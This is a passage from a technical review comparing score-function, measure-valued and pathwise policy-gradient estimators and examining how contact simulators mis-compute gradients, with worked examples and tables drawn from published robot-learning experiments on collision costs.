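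The test used the version that waits for the system to take the phantom's action instead of simulating the phantom, which Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad call a "frozen phantom". If the phantom starts at step k and the wait lasts ν steps, the phantom then follows the same path as the system, ν steps behind, and the shared costs cancel. This leaves the ν costs that the system incurred during the wait and the ν steps that the phantom still has to complete when the batch ends. The estimator charges the average cost for each of those steps instead of simulating them. The difference in cost between the two actions is then

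D = c_k + c_(k+1) + … + c_(k+ν−1) − νC,

where C is the average cost per step over the batch. For example, if the wait lasts three steps with costs of 5, 2 and 4, and the average cost is 3, then D = 11 − 9 = 2. The action that the system took was 2 units more expensive than the phantom's. The estimator weights each such difference according to the action probabilities and averages them over the batch.

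Freezing the phantoms had little effect on accuracy. In a version of the test with different parameters, frozen and simulated phantoms gave similar variances for most entries of the gradient, and freezing cut the computation time from 4 seconds to 2. The waits are short in this system because even the rarest combination of state and action occurs about once in 13 steps.

The comparison with the score-function method used 1,000-step batches. The frozen-phantom results come from 100 batches and the score-function results from 10,000. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the mean, and the variances are for a single batch.

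| State, action | True gradient | Frozen phantom | Variance | Score-function | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | −9.01 | −8.36 ± 0.22 | 1.2 | −6.73 ± 1.84 | 89,000 |
| 1, second | 18.68 | 17.93 ± 0.24 | 1.5 | 19.67 ± 2.26 | 136,000 |
| 1, third | −9.67 | −9.57 ± 0.21 | 1.2 | −12.93 ± 1.85 | 90,000 |
| 2, first | −45.95 | −46.16 ± 0.47 | 5.7 | −31.49 ± 4.77 | 584,000 |
| 2, second | 68.32 | 68.97 ± 0.47 | 5.8 | 46.05 ± 4.75 | 593,000 |
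| 2, third | −22.38 | −22.81 ± 0.54 | 7.6 | −14.55 ± 3.88 | 393,000 |

By these figures, estimating the first entry with a standard error of 10% takes about two batches with frozen phantoms and about 110,000 with the score-function method. Three of the frozen-phantom intervals narrowly miss the true value, as expected from the method's bias with small batches. With batches of only 100 steps, the bias was larger, and the estimate of the first entry was −7.85.

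The reported intervals and variances for the score-function estimator are inconsistent. With 10,000 batches, intervals this narrow would imply variances about ten times smaller than those reported. The intervals are probably wrong, because five of the six miss the true value even though the estimator should be almost unbiased here. If they were about three times as wide, as the reported variances imply, five of the six would contain the true value. Even the smaller variances would be thousands of times those of the frozen phantoms.

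A more serious problem is that the test used the score-function method in an unfavourable form. It had no baseline and multiplied each reward by the sum of all the scores since the start of the batch, up to 1,000 of them. Most of those scores are irrelevant, because under this policy only 12% of a state's influence carries over to the next step, so an action has almost no effect after three or four steps. The comparison method normally has a forgetting factor that gives older scores less weight, but Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad set it to 1, which means no forgetting, because any smaller value introduces bias.

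That bias would have been small here. A calculation from the published transition probabilities shows that a forgetting factor of 0.9 changes each entry of the gradient by at most about 3% and reduces the variances to a few hundred. Subtracting the average reward, as the frozen-phantom formula already does, would reduce them further, to roughly 10 to 40. Frozen phantoms would still be better, but by a factor of about 3 to 10 instead of 50,000 to 100,000.

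The comparison also uses one continuous run, which is the setting where frozen phantoms work best, but most simulated robot tasks restart after each run. Frozen phantoms also require the system to return to exactly the same state, which almost never happens for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

### How the ranking changes with the cost

Mohamed and colleagues varied the cost function and kept the distribution fixed as a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. They calculated the estimators' variances by numerical integration, so sampling error did not affect the comparison. For quadratic costs, as in the earlier worked example, the measure-valued method usually had the lowest variance, but the pathwise method had the lowest when the mean was far from the minimum of the cost.

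The cost exp(−kx²) is more like a safety cost because it resembles a penalty for entering a small danger zone. It is a smooth bump centred on 0 that narrows as k increases. The table gives the variance of a single estimate of the gradient with respect to the mean.

| | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.077 |
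| Measure-valued, independent samples | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

With the broad bump, the score-function variance is about 35 times the pathwise variance. With the narrow bump, it is about one-twelfth of the pathwise variance, because few samples land on the bump, but the slope can be steep where they do. The measure-valued estimator has the lowest variance in all three columns and uses two evaluations per estimate. Mohamed and colleagues point out that machine learning systems often learn the cost function itself during training, so the best estimator at the start may not be the best at the end. The same could happen with a safety critic whose predictions become sharper as it is trained on more collisions.

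In their largest experiment, they trained a Bayesian logistic regression classifier on a breast-cancer data set with 569 cases and 31 features. The model learned a mean and a standard deviation for each feature's weight, 62 parameters in total. With 50 samples per update, the pathwise method had lower variance and converged faster than the score-function method. With 5 samples, the score-function method needed a learning rate ten times smaller to avoid diverging.

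With coupling, the measure-valued method matched the pathwise variance without using the slope of the cost function. However, it needed two evaluations for each of the 62 parameters, or 124 for every one the score-function method used. Mohamed and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with equal numbers of evaluations. The plain score-function method still had higher variance than the measure-valued one, but with a moving-average baseline it performed best. A measure-valued estimator can therefore have much lower variance per sample and still be the worse choice for a given amount of computation. The cost function in this model was smooth, so the experiment doesn't show whether the result would hold for a yes-or-no cost.

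### Branching from the same state

Bhatt and colleagues tested the measure-valued method on a standard control task, swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright. The policy chooses a single number, the torque, by adding Gaussian noise to a linear function of the pendulum's position and speed. With their discount factor of 0.97, the two simulated branches needed for each update together average about 66 steps.

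The measure-valued method reached a higher average return than a score-function method similar to REINFORCE. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that lower gradient variance may explain this, but they report only returns and don't measure the variance. They mention no baseline for the score-function method, and every reward in this task is zero or negative. A baseline helps most when all rewards have the same sign, so the test may exaggerate the difference between the methods.

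Their theory has a similar limitation. It gives an upper bound on the variance of each method, and for a Gaussian policy the bound for the measure-valued method is smaller by a factor of π. But a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a lower variance on any particular task.

### Linear systems with a known gradient

Carvalho, Tateo and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Measure-Valued Derivatives for Policy Gradients*, compared the two actions using a critic's predictions, so they did not need to reset the simulator to the same state. They first tested this on linear-quadratic regulators, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward is quadratic. Standard numerical methods give the exact critic and the exact gradient for these systems.

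The tests used four systems, the smallest with two state variables and one action and the largest with six of each. Each system was unstable without control, and the starting policy stabilised it but was not optimal. Each test measured the errors in the estimated gradient's length and direction, and was repeated with 25 random seeds. All three estimators evaluated the critic the same number of times, and the score-function method had an exact baseline, so this comparison was fairer than most.

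With the exact critic, the pathwise estimator was the most accurate in both length and direction, and the measure-valued estimator was slightly better than the score-function one. This order held in the larger systems too. With six actions and a fixed noise level, a measure-valued estimate needs 12 evaluations. A score-function estimate needs only one, but the method took about as many evaluations overall to reach a low error, partly because its variance also tends to grow with dimension. Mohamed and colleagues show that for a cost that sums D separate terms, the variance can grow as D², because every score multiplies the whole cost, including terms that its parameter does not affect.

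The order changed when Carvalho and colleagues added an artificial error to the critic's prediction Q:

Q̂ = Q + αQ cos(2πf p·a + φ).

Here a is the action, α is the size of the error as a fraction of Q, and f is its frequency. The random direction p and phase φ keep the error from lining up with any one action. Only the size of the error affected the score-function and measure-valued estimates, but the pathwise estimates got worse as either size or frequency increased. During training, high-frequency errors slowed the pathwise method or stopped it from converging, while the other two still approached the best policy.

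Even an error with α = 0.01 can change the slope by up to 63% of Q per unit of action if f = 10. The policy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to the ripple's period, so with a single action the extra slopes almost cancel on average. The pathwise estimate is then nearly unbiased, but its variance is very large. Real critics have more complicated errors than a single regular ripple, and slower errors would not cancel this way.

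### Simulated robots and critics with jumps

Carvalho and colleagues next modified soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that normally differentiates through a neural-network critic. They replaced its pathwise estimator with a measure-valued or score-function one and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The tasks included four simulated walking and running robots, among them Ant, each trained for a million steps.

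Using one sample per state, the measure-valued version performed about as well as the original. For Ant, which has eight motors, one sample takes 32 evaluations of the critic. The score-function version failed on most tasks, even with the same number of evaluations. But Carvalho and colleagues deliberately left out the baseline to compare the estimators in their basic form, so this result doesn't show how a well-tuned score-function method would have done. Carvalho and Peters conclude that the pathwise estimator is not essential to soft actor-critic's performance, and suggest that other parts of the algorithm, such as its reward for varied actions, matter more.

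These robots touch the ground, but the algorithm takes all its slopes from the critic and never differentiates through the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test how contact affects pathwise gradients. The robots only maximise reward, with no safety limit.

Carvalho and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the problem of yes-or-no safety costs. Their critic was made of regression trees, which divide states and actions into regions and predict a constant value in each. The critic's value jumps at the edges of the regions, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so a pathwise estimate would be 0, as with a collision flag. A measure-valued estimate still works because it compares the critic's values at two actions, which can lie in different regions.

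They trained policies with this critic on a pendulum, a lunar lander and two navigation tasks in which an agent moves through a corridor or a room and is penalised for hitting a wall. The results were similar to or better than those of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard score-function algorithm. A score-function version with the tree critic was unstable, which they attribute to the lack of a baseline.

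PPO used a neural-network critic and did not reuse old data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient estimator. In the corridor, the trees represented the sharp changes in value more accurately than PPO's network, which may explain part of the advantage. The experiment does show that a measure-valued method can train a policy with a critic that has no useful slopes.

Little research on measure-valued policy gradients seems to have followed. Recent papers on weak derivatives, such as the 2026 work on financial price sensitivities, are mostly about other problems. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) presents only the score-function and pathwise estimators as canonical. No published experiment appears to compare all three estimators on a robot task with a safety limit.

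## Gradient errors measured in contact simulators

A differentiable simulator computes its gradients from the physics, unlike the critic in Carvalho and colleagues' robot experiments, and these gradients are least reliable at contact. The simulator may compute the motion almost correctly but return a wrong derivative. It may return the right derivative for every single run but miss a jump in outcome between runs, such as the change from a near miss to a hit. Or it may return the right derivative of an unrealistic model, such as one with a soft floor.

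### How simulators represent contact

Rigid bodies push on each other only while they touch. Newbury, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Differentiable Simulators*, express this with conditions on the contact force λ and the speed u at which the touching surfaces separate:

λ ≥ 0, u ≥ 0, λu = 0.

The contact force λ can only push the surfaces apart, the surfaces cannot move into each other, and λ is zero whenever they are separated. This last requirement is called a complementarity condition. Coulomb's law adds friction, a sideways force that is at most a fixed multiple of λ. When the surfaces slide, friction takes that maximum value and opposes the motion.

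Some simulators solve these conditions directly. They usually find the derivative by differentiating the conditions rather than every step of the solver. This derivative can be inaccurate if the solver stops before it has satisfied the conditions. Many simulators also simplify Coulomb's law by replacing its circular limit on the friction force with a square one, which biases the force towards the corners of the square.

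Penalty models, also called compliant models, replace rigid contact with a spring. Bodies may overlap slightly, and the force is the overlap depth times a stiffness k. Friction rises steeply but continuously with sliding speed until it reaches Coulomb's limit. Software can differentiate these formulas directly, but realistic contact requires a stiff spring. With k = 10,000 newtons per metre, a 40-kilogram robot sinks about 4 centimetres into the floor under its own weight. A spring 100 times stiffer reduces this to 0.4 millimetres, but a bounce then lasts only a tenth as long and so spans a tenth as many time steps.

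Impulse models treat a collision as an instant change of velocity, and their derivative depends on when the simulator applies that change. Position-based models move overlapping bodies apart, then compute their new velocities from the corrected positions.

### The bouncing ball

A ball starts at height p, falls at constant speed v without gravity and bounces off the floor without losing speed. It reaches the floor at time p/v, so its height at time T is

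v(T − p/v) = vT − p.

Raising the start by a centimetre lowers the final height by a centimetre, because the ball bounces later. The derivative is −1.

A simple impulse simulator moves the ball by vΔt in each time step and reverses its velocity at the end of the first step in which it overlaps the floor. If the ball moves down for n of the N steps, its final height is

p − nvΔt + (N − n)vΔt = p + (N − 2n)vΔt.

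A small enough change in p leaves n the same, so automatic differentiation returns +1. *DiffTaichi* (Hu, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), which presents a programming language for differentiable simulators, showed that this sign error persists however short the time step is. The simulated motion is still accurate. As p increases, the final height rises with slope +1, then drops by 2vΔt each time the ball needs another step to reach the floor. The average slope of this sawtooth is −1, but the derivative omits the drops.

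A finite-difference check can miss the error too. At a speed of 2 metres per second and a time step of 1/480 of a second, each tooth is about 4 millimetres wide. If the check changes the starting position by 1 millimetre, it usually stays on one tooth and gives the same wrong answer. A change of 10 centimetres spans many teeth and gives a slope close to −1.

Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022), in *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts*, ran this test on several simulators, using that speed and time step.

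| Contact model | Derivative of final height with respect to starting height |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | −1.00 |
| Complementarity, with collision time | −1.00 |
| Impulse, with collision time | −1.00 |
| Impulse, without collision time | +1.00 |
| Spring, in the simulator Warp | −1.57 |
| Spring, in the simulator Brax | +1.00 |
| Position-based, Warp | 0.00 |
| Position-based, Brax | −0.002 |

The position-based results are close to zero because these simulators put the overlapping ball back exactly on the floor, which erases any small difference in its starting height. The results from the two spring models differ even in sign, possibly because the models use different stiffnesses.

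In a second test, gradient descent adjusted a ball's initial velocity so that it would hit a target. Training found a solution with every simulator, but the sign of the first gradient determined which of two solutions it found. The ball bounced off the floor and a wall in one solution, and only off the floor in the other. Both had the same final loss, so success at the task could not be used to judge the gradients.

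The third test used one ball to push another towards a target. The exact derivatives of the loss with respect to the two starting positions were −0.40 and −0.32. No simulator matched them. One impulse model gave −0.72 and 0, and Warp's spring model gave +0.95 and −1.70. Several simulators nevertheless led to nearly optimal controls, which Zhong and colleagues could not explain. Three others led to controls so weak that the balls barely moved. In Warp, a spring constant of 100 made contact too soft to reproduce the collision, and one of 100,000 made learning unstable.

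### Correcting the collision time

The usual fix is to find when the bodies first touched, apply the impulse at that moment and then simulate the rest of the step. In *Jade* (2023), a physics engine that does this, the derivative in the ball test changes from +1 to the correct −1. The simplest way to estimate the collision time is to divide the overlap depth by the closing speed. This works for a ball hitting a flat floor, but Zhong, Han and colleagues found in *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* (2023) that existing methods were inaccurate when the direction of the contact force could change, as when two moving balls collide. They proposed a correction called TOI-Velocity, where TOI stands for time of impact.

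Dutta and Dey (2026), in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation*, showed that this correction also leaves an error, because the gap between curved bodies does not close at a constant rate in an oblique collision. For two convex bodies that move in a plane without rotating, the relative error in the derivative of the collision time is approximately

ε = |v| s sin β tan β / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

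Here v is the relative velocity, s is the time from first touch to the end of the step, β is the angle between the motion and a head-on approach, and ρ_A and ρ_B are the bodies' radii of curvature where they touch. Suppose the bodies approach at 2 metres per second, the step ends 5 milliseconds after they touch, and the radii add up to 10 centimetres. The error is then 7% when β is 45 degrees and 56% when β is 80 degrees.

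Dutta and Dey measured the error of TOI-Velocity by simulating a small disc that hit a fixed ellipse. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the median error in the whole gradient was 0.03% for a nearly head-on hit, 18% at 40 degrees and close to 100% at 60 degrees and above. Shortening the step reduced the error only in proportion. The simulator missed the collision in 26 of 50 cases at 80 degrees and 38 of 50 at 85 degrees, because the disc touched and left the ellipse between two checks.

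Their own method searches for the exact moment of contact and differentiates the condition that the bodies touch. Its gradients agreed with accurate finite differences to about twelve decimal places. They then used gradient descent to aim a simulated pinball flipper at 20 targets. With exact gradients every shot reached its target, whereas with TOI-Velocity none did, and the median miss was 7.2 centimetres. Including the flipper's rotation in TOI-Velocity's correction brought 10 of the 20 shots within a millimetre. The exact method so far covers only ellipsoids. The derivative of the collision time also grows without limit as a hit becomes a graze, which the method can't avoid because it comes from the physics itself.

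### Stiff springs and time steps

Spring models need a different repair because their collisions last for some time, so there is no single moment to apply an impulse. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) studied MuJoCo XLA, a differentiable version of a widely used robot simulator. With the simulator's default time step of 2 milliseconds, the distance travelled by an object thrown against a stiff surface oscillated as its initial velocity changed, and the gradient fluctuated widely. In a one-dimensional test, shorter steps reduced the gradient error of a spring model, but the impulse model's gradient still had the wrong sign.

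Using very short steps throughout a run would take too much time and memory. Paulus and colleagues therefore used adaptive integration, which computes each step with two methods of different accuracy and tries a shorter step if the results differ too much. For the same amount of computation, this reduced the gradient error in the test by several orders of magnitude. They also had to smooth parts of the collision detector, because switching between separate cases made the gradients inaccurate for boxes, cylinders and capsules.

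The derivative of a stiff spring can vary greatly between runs even when it is accurate. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another towards a goal for 200 steps. The pathwise estimator optimised the push better than the score-function estimator when the spring constant was 10, but worse when it was 1,000.

### Jumps that remain when the derivative is correct

Suh and colleagues also tested cases where each run has the right derivative but the outcome jumps. In one, the aim was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. The distance was constant over a range of throwing angles, so the pathwise estimate there was zero and training stalled. The score-function estimator made progress because random variation in the angle took some throws out of this flat region, and the estimator moved the angle toward the throws that went farther.

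In another test, a ball struck a pivoting bar, and the goal was to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The transfer increased as the aim moved toward the edge of the region where the ball hit the bar, and beyond that edge the ball missed. Pathwise training moved the aim past the edge and could not recover, while score-function training stopped at a safe distance from it.

A simplified version shows how the pathwise estimate can have the wrong sign. Let the reward be 1 + x when the ball's position x is at or below 0, and 0 when x is above 0 and the ball misses. Suppose the aim is θ = −0.1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. About 84% of shots hit, and the reward has slope 1 for these, so the pathwise estimate averages +0.84. But the density of shots at the edge is 2.42, and each shot that crosses it loses a reward of 1, so the true gradient is 0.84 − 2.42 = −1.58. Following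 the pathwise estimate would move the aim towards the edge and lower the expected reward.

Exact collision times do not solve this problem. Suh and colleagues used them in a simulated tennis task, in which a paddle had to bounce balls to a target, and the policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many of the balls. A small change in position can turn a hit into a miss or make the ball bounce off a different face of the paddle. Rounding off sharp corners makes these outcomes continuous, but they still change so steeply with position that the gradient estimates have empirical bias.

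Georgiev and colleagues measured how the error develops within a run by simulating a ball that bounced off a wall towards a target. They took 1,024 samples of each gradient type at each of 40 steps. The difference between the pathwise and score-function averages stayed small until the ball hit the wall and then grew. They used the score-function average in place of the true gradient, so the difference also includes that estimator's own noise, and the share due to pathwise error cannot be determined from this experiment.

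### Cutting the rollout at contact

Georgiev and colleagues used this result to build Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic (AHAC), an algorithm that stops differentiating a run when contact becomes too stiff. The first version measures the size of the physics derivative at each step. When the size exceeds a threshold, the algorithm ends the window and uses a critic to predict the remaining reward. On a one-legged hopping robot, this version earned more reward than SHAC, which uses fixed-length windows.

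The method was hard to scale up because parallel simulations reach stiff contact at different times, and cutting each one off separately did not improve performance. The full version of AHAC gives all the simulations the same window length and adjusts it during training. It treats the stiffness threshold as a constraint, with a multiplier for each step of the window. Across several walking and running tasks, AHAC earned about 40% more reward than algorithms that don't differentiate through the physics.

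If a robot makes stiff contact on entering a state, the cut removes the derivative of that state's reward with respect to earlier actions, even though the reward still depends on them. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Bundled Contact Gradients* that this discards information about how actions affect the motion through and after contact. The omission could matter more for a safety cost than for a walking reward, because a collision cost arises at the contact where the algorithm makes the cut.

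### Softened contact

Another approach keeps the derivative through contact but makes the contact softer. Zhang, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Barrier Smoothing for First-Order Policy Gradient with Contact Dynamics*, replace the zero in the complementarity condition with a small positive number μ. Suppose that z is the gap that would remain without a contact force, and that a force λ widens it to z + λ. The softened condition is

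λ(z + λ) = μ, so λ = (−z + √(z² + 4μ))/2.

With μ = 0, there is no force unless the bodies would otherwise overlap. With μ = 0.01, the force is 0.1 when the bodies would otherwise just touch and about 0.02 when they would otherwise be 0.5 apart. The softened bodies repel each other at a distance, so an obstacle affects the derivative before the robot touches it.

A larger μ lowers the variance of the pathwise gradient but increases its bias. In a simulated running robot, μ = 10⁻¹⁰ gave little bias but slow learning, while μ = 0.01 gave more bias and a lower final reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore increase μ only when a part of the robot is close to an obstacle but not touching it, because in their analysis most of the stiffness comes from such near contacts. This adaptive version earned more reward than either fixed setting. Their bound on the bias covers a single contact point without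 friction.

Aditya and colleagues measured how contact softness affects realism. They trained a simulated humanoid to copy four motions (running, jumping, fighting and dancing) and tested the policies in MuJoCo. Their simulator multiplies the contact force by 1/(1 + exp(−κd)), where d is the overlap depth, so a larger κ makes the force switch on more abruptly.

| Contact stiffness κ | Falls in 20 test runs | Extra foot penetration in the training simulator |
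|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

At the highest stiffness, ordinary SHAC made little progress. Aditya and colleagues fixed this by averaging over nearby states. When a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, their method makes ten copies of the robot, shifts the limb in contact by about a centimetre in each copy, simulates the copies for two control steps and continues from their average state. The averaging reduced the variance of the gradient, and the policies also worked on a real humanoid.

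They keep the contact continuous because averaging derivatives can't generally recover the effect of a jump. Averaging the states could also distort a collision cost. If half the copies hit an obstacle and half pass it, the simulator would calculate the cost from an average state that none of them reached.

Paulus and colleagues simulate motion with the original contact model but compute the derivative from a softened model, in which nearby objects exert small forces on each other. This preserves the simulated costs but makes the gradient deliberately inexact. In a task where a ball would otherwise miss both of a robot's hands, the ordinary gradient contained no information about how to reach it. The softened gradient allowed the planner to deflect the ball with one hand and catch it with the other.

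### Effects on a collision cost

None of these experiments trained a policy under a safety limit. Most measured reward or distance from a target, so applying their results to safety costs is an inference.

A pathwise gradient estimate of a collision flag would be wrong mainly because it omits the flag's jump from 0 to 1. Using exact collision times or softer contact forces would not remove that jump, so the designer would also have to replace the flag with a smooth cost.

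Penalizing impact speed instead of the collision itself would help only partly, depending on the shape of the obstacle. If a robot drives straight at a box, a small sideways shift at the corner changes the impact speed from its full value to zero, so the pathwise estimate is biased. With a round post of radius R, the speed into the surface is |v|√(1 − d²/R²), where d is the sideways distance from the centre of the post. This speed falls continuously to zero at the edge, so the pathwise estimate is unbiased. But the speed changes so steeply with d near the edge that the estimate has infinite variance whenever grazing hits are possible.

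A wrong derivative of the step would do the most damage to graded costs that depend on motion after a contact. Suppose that the bouncing ball starts at a height of 1 metre, falls at 2 metres per second and must be no higher than 0.9 metres after one second. It ends at 1 metre, 0.1 metres above the limit. A simulator that returns a derivative of +1 predicts that lowering the start by 0.05 metres will halve the excess, but the change increases the excess to 0.15 metres. The multiplier then increases and pushes the policy further in the wrong direction. A walking robot could have the same problem with a cost for approaching an obstacle, because each footstep is a contact that affects the robot's later position.

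A missed collision is worse than an error in the gradient alone because it also makes the cost wrong. If the simulator misses a grazing hit between two time steps, it records a cost of 0. The estimated constraint value is then too low, and score-function and measure-valued gradients are also wrong because they use the same costs.

An unrealistic contact model also affects all three estimators. A force that acts at a distance might push a simulated robot away from an obstacle that the real robot would hit, so the simulator would count too few collisions. Comparing estimators within that simulator wouldn't reveal the problem, since they could all give the same gradient for the wrong model. Revealing it requires a test in another simulator or on a real robot. A test in another simulator is still limited by that simulator's contact model. For example, MuJoCo, which Aditya and colleagues used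 for their comparison, also lets bodies overlap slightly.

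## Training experiments that combine pathwise and score-function gradients

In a contact simulator, pathwise gradients are often accurate while a robot moves freely and wrong when it hits something. Score-function gradients are usually noisier, but they don't use the simulator's derivatives. Several research groups have therefore combined the two. Choosing how much weight to give each is hard because an algorithm can judge its estimates only from the batch of runs that produced them.

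### Inverse-variance weighting

Let ĝ₁ be a pathwise estimate and ĝ₀ a score-function estimate of the same gradient. A mixture of them has the form

ĝ = αĝ₁ + (1 − α)ĝ₀,

with α between 0 and 1. If the two estimates are independent and have variances V₁ and V₀, the variance of the mixture is α²V₁ + (1 − α)²V₀. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁).

This is inverse-variance weighting. If the score-function variance V₀ is 4 and the pathwise variance V₁ is 1, the pathwise estimate gets 80% of the weight and the mixture has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either estimate alone. Parmas and colleagues used this rule in their total propagation algorithm, which mixes the estimates at each step of a run. When chaotic physics makes V₁ very large, the weight shifts to the score-function estimate.

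The rule minimises variance, which is the same as minimising error only if both estimates are unbiased. It also relies on variances measured from the batch. The table applies the rule to three versions of the running example, with batches of 1,000 runs.

| Safety cost | Weight on the pathwise estimate | Average of the mixture | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 past the boundary | 100% | 0 | 0.103 |
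| Ramp 0.001 wide | 100% in 90% of batches, about 0.02% in the rest | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| 1 plus the depth of intrusion | 92% | 0.058 | 0.153 |

With the collision flag, the measured pathwise variance is 0, so the rule gives no weight to the correct estimate. With the narrow ramp, both estimates are unbiased, but their mixture averages a tenth of the true gradient. In most batches every run misses the ramp, and the rule relies on a pathwise estimate of 0. When a run does hit the ramp, the measured variance jumps to about 1,000 and the rule discards the pathwise estimate. Larger batches eventually fix this error for the ramp, but not for the other two costs, because both of their variances shrink at the same rate as the batch grows and α stays the same.

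### The α-order estimator

Suh and colleagues proposed a mixture that limits the weight on the pathwise estimate when the two estimates disagree. Their alpha-order batched gradient (AoBG) chooses α to minimise the measured variance of the mixture, subject to

ε + αB ≤ γ.

Here B = ‖ĝ₁ − ĝ₀‖ is the distance between the two estimates, ε is a bound on the likely error of the score-function estimate, and γ is the largest error that the user will accept. The error of the mixture is at most the score-function error plus αB, so if ε is a valid bound, the total error stays within γ. The solution is

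α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁) if this satisfies the limit, and α = (γ − ε)/B otherwise.

If ε alone exceeds γ, the batch is too small to guarantee the required accuracy, and AoBG uses only the score-function estimate.

The confidence term ε comes from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average:

ε = √(2s² ln((d + 1)/δ)/N) + (2R/3N) ln((d + 1)/δ).

In this formula s² is the mean square of the single-run score-function estimates, d is the number of parameters, N is the number of runs, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. R is a limit on how far a single run's estimate can lie from the average. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so Suh and colleagues treat R as another adjustable setting. They acknowledge that this is not fully rigorous but report that it works well in simulation.

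In the running example with 1,000 runs, δ = 5% and R = 3, the confidence term is about 0.048. The pathwise estimate is always 0, so the two estimates typically differ by 0.103. The result then depends on γ.

| Tolerance γ | Weight on the pathwise estimate | Typical value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.103 |
| 0.08 | 31% | 0.071 |
| 0.12 | 70% | 0.031 |
| 0.16 | 100% | 0 |

A tolerance of 0.16 is larger than the gradient itself, so an estimate of 0 counts as accurate enough. Choosing γ well requires a rough idea of the gradient's size. The right γ also depends on the batch size, because ε rises from about 0.048 with 1,000 runs to about 1.1 with 10.

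In the original experiments, AoBG avoided the pathwise estimator's failures on the wall and pivoting-bar problems. It learned slightly faster than the score-function estimator in the friction and tennis tasks. In a task where one block pushed another, it switched to whichever estimator suited the stiffness of the contact.

### Testing for implausibly small gradient variance

Onoda and colleagues' Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG) method replaces the tolerance with a statistical test. Like the Poincaré inequality, the test detects when the sampled gradients are too small and too similar to account for the spread of the costs.

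The test takes a quadratic cost as its standard of smoothness. Suppose that the cost has average slope g and the same curvature L in each of D directions, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The cost then has variance σ²‖g‖² + ½DL²σ⁴, and its gradient has variance DL²σ². Eliminating L gives

gradient variance = 2 × (cost variance)/σ² − 2‖g‖².

In the earlier example, f(x) = x² with σ = 1, the cost variance is 4θ² + 2 and the average slope is 2θ. The formula therefore gives 4, which matches the pathwise variance.

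Real costs are not exactly quadratic, and a batch gives only approximate variances. DDCG therefore accepts the pathwise estimate if

v̂ + ε_v ≥ 2(1 − c) V̂[f]/σ² − 2‖ḡ‖²,

where v̂ is the measured variance of the pathwise gradients, ε_v is an allowance for error in that measurement, V̂[f] is the measured variance of the costs and ḡ is the average pathwise gradient. The setting c, between 0 and 1, controls how far the cost may depart from a quadratic. If the inequality holds, DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting. Otherwise it uses the score-function estimate alone.

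For the collision flag, the left side is 0 and the right side, with c = 0.3, is 1.4 × 0.0475, or 0.067. The test fails, so DDCG correctly rejects the pathwise estimate. It also rejects the pathwise estimate for the graded cost in the third row of the earlier table, where the left side is about 0.05 and the right side is 0.14.

This test can miss a jump when the objective also contains a large smooth term. Suppose an algorithm applies the test to the combined objective 5x − 20C, where C is the collision flag and 20 is the multiplier. Every pathwise gradient is 5, but the true gradient is 2.9. The average slope is large enough to make the right side of the inequality negative, so the test passes and DDCG uses the wrong gradient. Testing the safety cost separately avoids the problem.

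DDCG's setting, c, is easier to choose than AoBG's tolerance, γ, because γ is in the same units as the gradient. Measuring the cost in millimetres instead of metres would require a γ 1,000 times larger, but c would need no adjustment because both sides of the DDCG inequality scale together. Onoda and colleagues also found that, on a simple linear cost with d parameters, AoBG's check needed about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples as DDCG's to reach the same precision, or about 65 times as many for 128 parameters. They caution that this result applies only to the checks, not to the accuracy of the final gradients.

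### The original tasks repeated

Onoda and colleagues repeated the experiments of Suh and colleagues and added three standard robot tasks. The table gives the tolerance they used for AoBG on each task, along with the performance of plain inverse-variance weighting.

| Task | AoBG tolerance γ | Inverse-variance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ball with wall, gradient accuracy | 0.005 | Biased near the collision |
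| Pushing, soft contact | 1,000 | Worked |
| Pushing, stiff contact | 100 million | Worked |
| Friction | 30,000 | Stalled |
| Tennis | 1,000 | Stalled |
| CartPole | 1 | Worked |
| Hopper | 100,000 | Worked |
| Ant | 1 million | Worked |

The paper's list of settings gives 10 million for stiff pushing instead of 100 million, but the range is enormous either way. DDCG used c = 0.3 on the first five tasks, and it solved the optimisation tasks about equally well with any c from 0.1 to 0.9.

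In the ball-with-wall task, both AoBG and DDCG detected the jump in distance with 1,000 samples and moved weight to the score-function estimate. With 10 samples and the same tolerance, AoBG gave the pathwise estimate no weight, even at angles where it was accurate. DDCG still distinguished the smooth regions from the jump.

On the pushing task with soft contact and only three samples, AoBG again relied on the score-function estimate and learned slowly, while DDCG kept using pathwise gradients and learned faster. To do the same, AoBG would have needed a tolerance above roughly 50,000, but it performs poorly on tennis at that setting. Onoda and colleagues expected stiff contact, with a spring constant 100 times higher, to bias the pathwise gradients. However, both methods succeeded with weights close to those of plain inverse-variance weighting, which suggests that stiffness increased the variance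 but that the increase was still visible in the samples.

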